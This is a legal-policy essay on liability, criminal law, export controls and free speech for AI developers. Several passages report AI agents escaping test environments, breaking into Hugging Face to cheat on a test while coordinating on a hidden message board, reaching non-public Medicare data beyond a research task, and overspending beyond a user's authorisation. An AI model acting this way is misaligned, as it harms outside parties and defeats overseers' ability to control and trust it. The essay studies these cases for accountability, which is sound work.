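Even perfect liability rules give a firm little reason to prevent a harm much greater than the firm's value. For example, a company worth $10 billion might have a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $300 million would remove the risk.

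The expected harm is 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. A precaution that would prevent this harm costs $300 million, so under the Hand formula the company is clearly negligent if it does not take the precaution. But the company can lose no more than the $10 billion it is worth, because its shareholders do not normally have to pay its debts. Its own expected loss is therefore 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will not spend $300 million to save $100 million.

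Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court would award. With these figures, only a company worth more than $30 billion would buy the precaution. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the threshold would be $60 billion. The leading AI developers are worth far more than that, so for a harm of this size the problem is worse among smaller firms, including those that adapt other companies' open-weight models. A pandemic could cost many trillions of dollars, more than even the leading developers could pay.

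One advantage of negligence here is that a firm that takes due care owes nothing if the harm happens anyway. If a precaution cost $80 million and only halved the risk, the $10 billion company would still buy it, because it would remove the company's entire expected liability of $100 million. Under strict liability, the company would still face half of that liability. This advantage depends on the company knowing what a court will count as due care, which is doubtful while AI safety practices are still developing.

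As the number of users grows, victims have a harder time collecting damages. The developer of a popular model may face more claims than it can pay, and the individual attackers usually lack the assets to pay a judgment.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI built the agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026, ran them and set their task. It was therefore the developer, deployer and user, and there was no criminal user to blame. Most of the possible claims still have serious weaknesses, although this should be an easier case than the hospital's.

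OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit security flaws. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts that the agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. They coordinated through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials exposed in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

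The strongest evidence of carelessness is OpenAI's own technical report, which shows that in the weeks before the breach the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping from their test environments (summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Those signs would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents and slowed some research to improve security, but American rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using later improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

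| Who could sue | Whom | Claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Negligent testing | The cost of investigation and repair may count as purely financial loss |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Defective product | OpenAI was using the agents internally and had not sold them |
| Users whose data the agents exposed | OpenAI | Negligent testing | Exposure alone may not count as an injury |
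| The same users | Hugging Face | Negligent security | Reasonable security might not have stopped the agents |
| A public-interest group | OpenAI | Unfair business practices | The group must show its own loss, and the law offers no damages |

Product liability does not apply here because it depends on a company selling or distributing something. Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the sources of harm that product liability does not cover, along with stolen weights and many open-weight releases. Negligence covers all of these, but it does not readily compensate a company for staff time and lost business. Hugging Face would have a better claim if the agents had damaged its equipment or destroyed data that a court would treat as property.

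The group in the last row is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in California on 29 September 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation or using unfair practices that threaten serious harm. LASST claims a loss because it diverted staff and resources to responding to the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so showing a loss may be easier than it looks.

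LASST will find it harder to prove what OpenAI knew. The suit relies partly on a California computer-crime statute that covers people who *knowingly* access a computer without permission. LASST alleges that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. But an agent is not a legal person, and the company did not learn of the breach until a week later. The missed warnings are stronger evidence of carelessness than of knowledge.

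A California law signed in 2025 bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable and whether they caused it. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach. Unlike Hugging Face's users, a state can often enforce its consumer-protection law without having suffered a loss.

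### Whether negligence can adapt

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. But he told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. Technology changes quickly in both fields, and judges cannot write the technical standards. But they can consider what a competent company would have done, and the answer changes as better precautions become available.

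A company also cannot excuse carelessness by showing that the rest of its industry is equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Many other tugs lacked radios too, but Judge Hand's court found the owners liable because radios were cheap and useful. A court could apply the same reasoning to a safeguard that few AI developers use.

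Computer security is only a moderately encouraging precedent. Companies now encrypt data and install patches partly because they fear lawsuits, but large breaches remain common, and many victims recover little because they cannot prove that a breach injured them. Claims against AI developers for financial loss would face the same limits.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also argues that AI largely fits traditional liability law, and criticises scholars who treat it as uniquely disruptive. Some evidence problems are less serious than they first appear. Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without examining the software. Ramakrishnan wants courts to apply this reasoning to AI models more generally. If a model did something that would plainly be a crime or an intentional wrong for a person,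 a jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would help most when a model malfunctions, and less when it competently carries out a criminal's instructions.

Abungu proposes changing how courts treat foreseeability when AI agents act with little or no human supervision. In states that consider foreseeability at the duty stage, judges would accept as a general matter that such agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or a conflict with human intentions. A developer could no longer end a case early by arguing that the exact sequence of events was too strange to predict, but could still make that argument to the jury when disputing breach or proximate cause.

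The justification is that developers chose to make their systems unpredictable. They could have built simpler systems that people can understand, but preferred complex ones because they perform better. They also gave up control over individual decisions by letting the systems learn their own strategies. Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they created. Critics could reply that no simple, transparent system can do what a general-purpose model does, so the only choice was whether to build one. But a company that chooses an activity with unpredictable dangers can still reasonably owe a duty of care to the people it endangers. Abungu would let the jury decide which precaution the company should have taken.

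The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help Hugging Face recover its costs. It also offers little guidance on how to divide responsibility when several parties contribute to a harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that general foreseeability can establish a duty but cannot apportion fault between a user and a developer. In one of its examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship.

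Yao proposes that courts use the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. The man had authorised it to contact people, but not to spend that much money, so responsibility would begin to move from him towards the developer when the agent overspent. This is a sensible way to use evidence that earlier courts never had. It works much better for a closed service that keeps records than for an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer, where the attacker can delete them.

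More liability could also increase developers' fear of lawsuits, which Ramakrishnan warns discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends heavily on them to do so. Axios expects company lawyers to push for less candour, because an honest warning can later be used to prove that a harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's technical report and the outside review it commissioned are among the best evidence available to anyone suing over the Hugging Face breach, and a more cautious legal department might have advised against publishing either.

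## Criminal law when the tool supplies the skill

If the police found the man who destroyed the hospital's records, the prosecutor would have an easier case than the hospital's lawyers. Serious crimes generally require a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Breaking into the network is the act. On the state of mind, Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that most ordinary American criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted *knowingly*, which means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Some require an intention to break the law, while others accept *recklessness*, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A court can treat a defendant who deliberately avoided learning the facts as having known them.

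Using AI gives the man no defence. Just Security compares the model to a human accomplice, whose help would not make the main offender any less guilty. But AI affects how prosecutors prove his intent and how long the police have to stop him.

### What skill and preparation gave the police

Difficult crimes take time to prepare, and preparation leaves evidence. Someone who wanted to break into a hospital's network might once have spent months studying, buying tools, asking questions on forums and testing programs. Evidence of that preparation would make it hard for a jury to believe that he got in by accident. He might also have needed partners. American prosecutors can often charge people with conspiracy for agreeing to commit a crime, even before they carry it out, and any of the partners may inform on the others.

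The law of attempt relies on preparation too. Thinking about a crime is legal, so courts require a suspect to have done enough to show that he means it. Many American states require a "substantial step", such as scouting the target or collecting materials, and English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". The police can arrest him after that point and before the harm occurs, if there is enough time.

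An AI agent can leave almost no time to intervene before a crime. RAND's agents needed less than an hour for each practice break-in. A person who uses an agent needs no partner, and prosecutors cannot charge him with conspiring with a program. Possessing the model is also weak evidence of criminal intent. Many states punish people who possess burglar's tools and intend to use them, but having software that millions of people use to write emails is less suspicious than holding a crowbar in a stranger's garden at midnight.

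The user's intentions may also be less clear. Suppose he had told the agent to check whether the hospital's records were secure, and it deleted them in the process. A jury might believe he never meant to destroy anything, whereas an intruder who had typed each command himself could not plausibly claim that.

Using AI also creates evidence. A written request for help destroying a hospital's records is better proof of intent than owning programming manuals. The developer of a closed model may have the whole conversation, and may notice it before the attack. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, the police have to find him before they can read any record of the conversation.

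### Helping with someone else's crime

The hospital may want the prosecutor to charge the model's developer as well. A person who *aids and abets* a crime is guilty of it too, but the prosecutor must prove that the helper did something to further the crime and meant it to succeed, not just that the helper knew about it.

The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their services to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in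 another's wrongdoing", and the companies had given Islamic State the same service as everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack.

An AI developer with millions of users is usually in the same position. It knows that some of them are criminals, but not that a particular user plans to attack a particular hospital. Under the Hand formula, omitting a safeguard can become negligent as the number of users grows. But a rise in the number of capable actors does not by itself make the developer liable for aiding and abetting their crimes, because a developer with ten million users knows no more about any one of them than a developer with a thousand.

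The comparison with Twitter is imperfect because Twitter carried messages for people who had their own means of attack, whereas a model may write the program that breaks in. The Court also allowed that cases about unusually dangerous goods might be decided differently. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which it had upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiracy after the company kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. A developer that sold a specialised attack tool to an obviously criminal customer would be more like that company than like Twitter.

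Two prosecutions that Just Security compares show what can count as evidence of purpose. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, edited the advertisements to disguise them and coached customers on getting past the site's rules. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. The judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove intent, but they gave no reason for dropping it, so the case is weaker authority than a judgment would have been.

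A firm that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and advertises it to fraudsters would look like Backpage. The developer of a general-purpose model looks more like FedEx, even if it has ignored warnings. Federal prosecutors seem to agree. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency when he said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. A later administration could take a different position, but it would still have to prove intent.

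### A break-in that nobody intended

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of public ones, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had made the server carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

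Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), named unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits this offence by intentionally causing access that they know is unauthorised. Data is restricted only if an access-control system protects it.

Even the guilty act is in dispute. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived code from the website sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. If the agent only used that entrance, it may not have reached restricted data. OpenAI's description of the test file and the server instructions suggests that it did more, but when Martin wrote, neither the company nor the government had released the agent's logs. The same argument could arise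 under American law. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) cites a 2022 appeal ruling that people who collect public data without bypassing a technical barrier do not typically break the federal computer-intrusion statute.

Suppose a court found that the access was unauthorised. The agent carried it out, but it is not a legal person, so in law it cannot commit an offence or have intent or knowledge. The user who set the task asked for research on medical spending and neither intended nor knew about the access to restricted data, so they lacked a guilty mind.

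OpenAI is a legal person, but it also appears to have lacked a guilty mind. A prosecutor would have to attribute both intention and knowledge to the company. The Criminal Code helps with intention, which a court can infer from a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. But OpenAI had recorded the incident only by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and what it learned in August does not show that it had the required knowledge in June. Hattie thought that proving fault would be "very difficult" where an agent acts in ways its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

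The Hugging Face breach a month later raised the same problem in the United States. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* asks whether OpenAI was criminally reckless, given that it had co-authored a paper predicting this behaviour. The main American intrusion offences require more than recklessness. One covers intruders who recklessly cause damage, but only if they gained access intentionally. Mills reported in October 2026 that nobody had filed charges over either breach.

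### Making it a crime not to prevent harm

On 10 November 2026, Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. Under one of them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), officials would consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise developers for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks or reporting incidents late.

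Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that no other country has a criminal offence for AI companies that cause harm. Australia does not have one yet either. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the accepted recommendations create no new reporting duty. When a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

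The idea comes from Britain's Bribery Act 2010, under which a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* (葉, 2026) points out that the British offence depends on a crime committed by a person, while the Australian one would depend only on what the model did. It could therefore cover a breach like the Medicare one, where perhaps nobody committed a crime.

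Parliament would still have to define "harmful conduct". Kolt notes that frontier AI statutes in California and New York refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. That wording only partly avoids the question of whether a model can commit a crime, because those crimes depend on a state of mind. A person who takes someone else's coat by mistake is not a thief, so a court would have to decide what counts as a mistake by a model.

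American legislators have proposed something similar. In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Mills, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable for leaving out reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. The bill's prospects are uncertain because Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

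Critics can fairly object that such offences would punish ordinary development. Every frontier developer has reason to know that its models can find security flaws, because the same ability makes them useful to programmers. A developer's guilt would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and after a disaster a prosecutor can nearly always name another safeguard the developer might have added. People could go to prison for something close to negligence. The threat of prosecution, like the threat of lawsuits, could also discourage companies from testing for dangerous abilities.

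Requiring proof of real recklessness would answer much of this objection. In 2007 California's Supreme Court ruled on the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs had killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. It held that a person can be guilty of murder without intending to kill if they knew that their conduct endangered someone's life. Just Security suggests that a developer might face charges on comparable facts, for example if it ignored repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm when it had a workable safeguard.

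Few cases would meet that standard. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, although prosecutors argued that executives had known about the defect. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a show, but not the company. But it is harder for a company to plead ignorance after repeated incidents. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about its models' behaviour, so it could not easily claim to be surprised by another similar breach.

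Courts could also change how they attribute fault to companies. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), an American corporation can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and partly for the company's benefit. Just Security expects that courts will face growing pressure to treat AI agents like employees for this purpose. But the 1909 rule attributes an employee's guilty mind to the company, and the law does not recognise a guilty mind in an AI agent. A court would have to invent one, which is a large step to take without a legislature.

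A duty to report is easier to defend. The review recommended that Australia consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI took about a month to tell the government after recording the Medicare breach, and did so by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. If the law had set a deadline of a few days, a prosecutor would have needed to prove only that the company knew about the breach and did not report it in time. The duty would not restrict ordinary development. But companies could avoid it by not looking for incidents, so the law would also have to require them to monitor.

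### Where the police can find the offender

Existing criminal law works best against people who choose to commit a crime and leave enough evidence for the police to identify them. In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who, police said, had used ChatGPT to help write a program to get into a mobile phone company's systems with stolen passwords. The boys allegedly opened more than 100 phone lines and sold them. Japan needed no new offence because its law already prohibited logging in with someone else's password.

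A bombing in California three months later shows both the reach and the limits of the old law. A man attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and died in the explosion. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Federal prosecutors charged another man with supporting terrorism, accusing him of shipping the bomber about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate. They alleged that he shared the bomber's extreme views. A prosecutor would lack that kind of evidence of purpose against a company whose chatbot had answered a stranger's questions. The shipments also left a trail. The accused man died in custody before the allegations could be tested at trial, and no penalty could have deterred the bomber, who was willing to die.

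Cases like these cannot show what share of AI-assisted offenders the police catch, because nobody prosecutes the ones they miss. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a Senate hearing in which a security executive said that an AI model had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and tried more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. Intrusion law clearly covers that attacker, but prosecutors can use it only if investigators identify the attacker and the authorities where the attacker lives will make an arrest.

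## Export controls, published knowledge and free speech

Export controls are meant to work before an attack, by keeping dangerous items away from foreign buyers who might misuse them, whereas criminal law mostly applies afterward. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders.

### A list, a licence and a few suppliers

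The main American export control system covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list that describes each item in technical detail. An exporter finds its product on the list, checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and applies for a licence if the regulations require one. For example, a company that makes large fermenters, which can grow either vaccines or anthrax, needs a licence to ship them to many countries.

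The controls also cover knowledge. Sending the fermenter's blueprints abroad may require a licence, and so may showing them to a foreign engineer in Ohio. BIS treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*.

Export controls rely on a few identifiable suppliers holding the item. BIS can write to the handful of companies that make a fermenter, inspect their records and penalise them for breaking the rules. It has much less power over something that anyone can copy. Export controls also do little about misuse at home, because nothing crossed a border if the man who attacked the hospital was an American who downloaded an American model.

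### The exclusion for published information

American export controls generally do not apply to information that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the controls once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exclusion to the value that American free-speech law places on access to information. The exclusion is also practical, because a licensing rule cannot stop a foreign government from reading what is in a public library.

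Publishing a blueprint used to leave most of the work to the reader. Someone who read a paper on fermenters still had to build one, and might need parts that BIS controlled. But someone who downloads a model's weights needs only a computer that can run the model.

Because of this exclusion, even if weights were on the control list, a company could probably release a model's weights to the whole world without a licence. It would need a licence to sell one copy to a foreign bank, even though a public release gives up control of the model more completely.

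The regulation has exceptions, however. BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as gun designs posted online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-guided machine tool. The government therefore already treats some files as too close to a finished weapon to count as mere information. It could write a similar exception for model weights, though it would have to defend it under the First Amendment.

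### The American rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added model weights to the control list for the first time. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and required a licence to export their weights to any country. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of ability, but this measure becomes less reliable over time as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation.

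The rule did not cover open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model was above the threshold. This was sensible, since restricting a model does little good when anyone can download a stronger one. But it meant that each advance in open-weight models, by a developer in any country, would free more closed models from control.

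The controls on weights never took practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month BIS announced it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The Trump administration's stated reason was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

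### The order to withdraw two models

A year later, the same administration used export controls against a single AI company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

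The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this one enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic disputes this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that people already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

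The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. BIS had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

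The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order also applied to people from other countries, such as Canada, and to people with no link to military intelligence. Commerce also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which fits better but covers only exports. It was unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything, because a foreign customer sends a question and receives an answer while the model's weights stay on machines the company controls.

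Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control, each of which affects different people.

| What the government controls | Whom it affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a closed model | Foreign employees who can reach them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Answers containing controlled technical information | Users who ask for that information | Someone must identify those answers, or stop the model from giving them |
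| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Using a model may not count as an export |

Controlling the weights is the easiest to justify legally, because the weights are the technology itself. But it could shut out some of the foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) similarly argues that rules intended to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

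Controlling a model's answers addresses the harm more directly than controlling the model itself. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a model to write guidance software for a missile, and so gains the controlled knowledge without possessing the model. A licensing system can deal with a company that sends one set of blueprints to one buyer, but it can hardly deal with millions of conversations whose content nobody knows in advance.

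To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would probably have to argue that using a model amounts to a "release" of its technology. Its best evidence would be *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The rule on deemed exports also excludes *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable version from it. By the same reasoning, answering a question should not count as a release just because the answer could be used for distillation.

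Congress seems to have had similar doubts about whether the existing statute clearly covers remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links the bill to a perceived "cloud loophole".

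The dispute ended before any court settled the matter. Commerce first allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. It then lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported that access would begin returning on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the wider system that emerged that year as licensing in practice, though the government has not published its framework.

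The order's effect on security is also uncertain. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an earlier version of Mythos completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two. Around the time of the order, two Chinese companies released open-weight models with strong coding abilities. These facts don't show that anyone had matched Mythos 5, and a short delay can help defenders. But the order also took the model away from defenders, including those in the United States.

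### China's draft list

China has its own reasons to restrict exports, because its companies make the best open-weight models. Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that Beijing was apparently considering restrictions that would include these models. The draft that followed on 16 October lists 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters.

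The draft treats hosted models very differently than the American order does. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

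The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that no government can take back copies that people outside China already have. The simplified licence may matter more, because if it applies to unreleased models, officials could delay or refuse a release before copies spread abroad. The Commerce Ministry named preventing misuse among its aims, but a government could use the same power to keep a commercial advantage. Whatever the motive, the United States cannot count on Chinese law to limit what Americans can download.

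### Dangerous instructions in American courts

An American law that required permission to publish weights would have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are most hostile to a *prior restraint*, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before anyone hears it. They also apply *strict scrutiny* to most laws that restrict speech because of its content, so the government must show a compelling need and restrict no more speech than necessary. They apply a test that is easier for the government to meet when a law regulates what something does and affects speech only incidentally.

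*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best-known case in which a judge stopped a publication. Howard Morland, a journalist, had used public sources and interviews to write a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide. Building the bomb took a large industrial base and an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so only a government could have used the article. But the judge thought it might help a medium-sized country get the bomb sooner, and that nobody could undo a nuclear war. The government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine then published the article. The ruling is weak authority because it was one trial judge's preliminary order and no appeals court ruled on it.

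In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue a publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin Press had sold about 13,000 copies of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that almost anyone could have used. One reader followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Paladin had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended the book to help criminals. The court made clear that foreseeing misuse would not normally be enough for liability. The developer of a general-purpose model would never make Paladin's concession, so the ruling is little threat to it.

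*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) arose from export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government required a licence because foreigners might use it to hide their messages. Cryptographers could learn from the code, and anyone with a computer and some programming knowledge could run it, including criminals, foreign spies and banks protecting their customers. A federal appeals court ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court reasoned that programmers use *source code*, the form of a program that people can read, to explain ideas to each other, and that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, a firm deadline or proper review by a court. It later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the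 rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but does not bind other courts.

The litigation over printable guns tested the same argument on files for making a weapon. In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted designs for a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times before the State Department told the group to take them down as an unlicensed export. Anyone with a suitable printer could have used them, including people who would fail a gun dealer's background check. In 2016 a federal appeals court declined to block the government while the group's lawsuit continued, and did not decide whether the files were speech. The administration settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued to stop it. The Commerce Department later took over these controls and adopted the exception for files that are ready to print. Copies of the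 designs remained available on other websites throughout.

In 1999, Congress also made it a crime to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent to further a federal crime of violence. The statute also bars giving this information to a particular person known to be planning such a crime. Congress was worried about bomb-making instructions that anyone could read on the internet, but the offence depends on what the teacher intended or knew, however many people read the instructions. The statute would cover an extremist who posts a bomb recipe for followers to use, but would rarely cover a developer whose model gives the same recipe to a stranger. It does not cover hacking instructions.

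The hydrogen bomb article concerned enormous harm that only governments could cause. *Hit Man* and the pistol designs could help many people kill, but only a few victims at a time. American judges have therefore rarely had to consider material that could enable many people to cause large-scale harm. None of these precedents made the number of capable readers a legal test, although a court applying strict scrutiny could consider that number when deciding how badly the government needs the restriction.

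### Text, machine or service

If weights are like text, a law requiring a licence to publish them would face much the same objections as the licensing rule in *Bernstein*. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", because they are made from human expression and model how people express themselves. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that the First Amendment protects a model's answers because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits.

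Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. A programmer can read source code and criticise the idea in it, but nobody can read billions of numbers in that way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a chatbot may give an opinion about the best Beatle that neither the user nor anyone at the developer holds, which makes the opinion hard to call a message from one person to another. But the essay accepts that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment.

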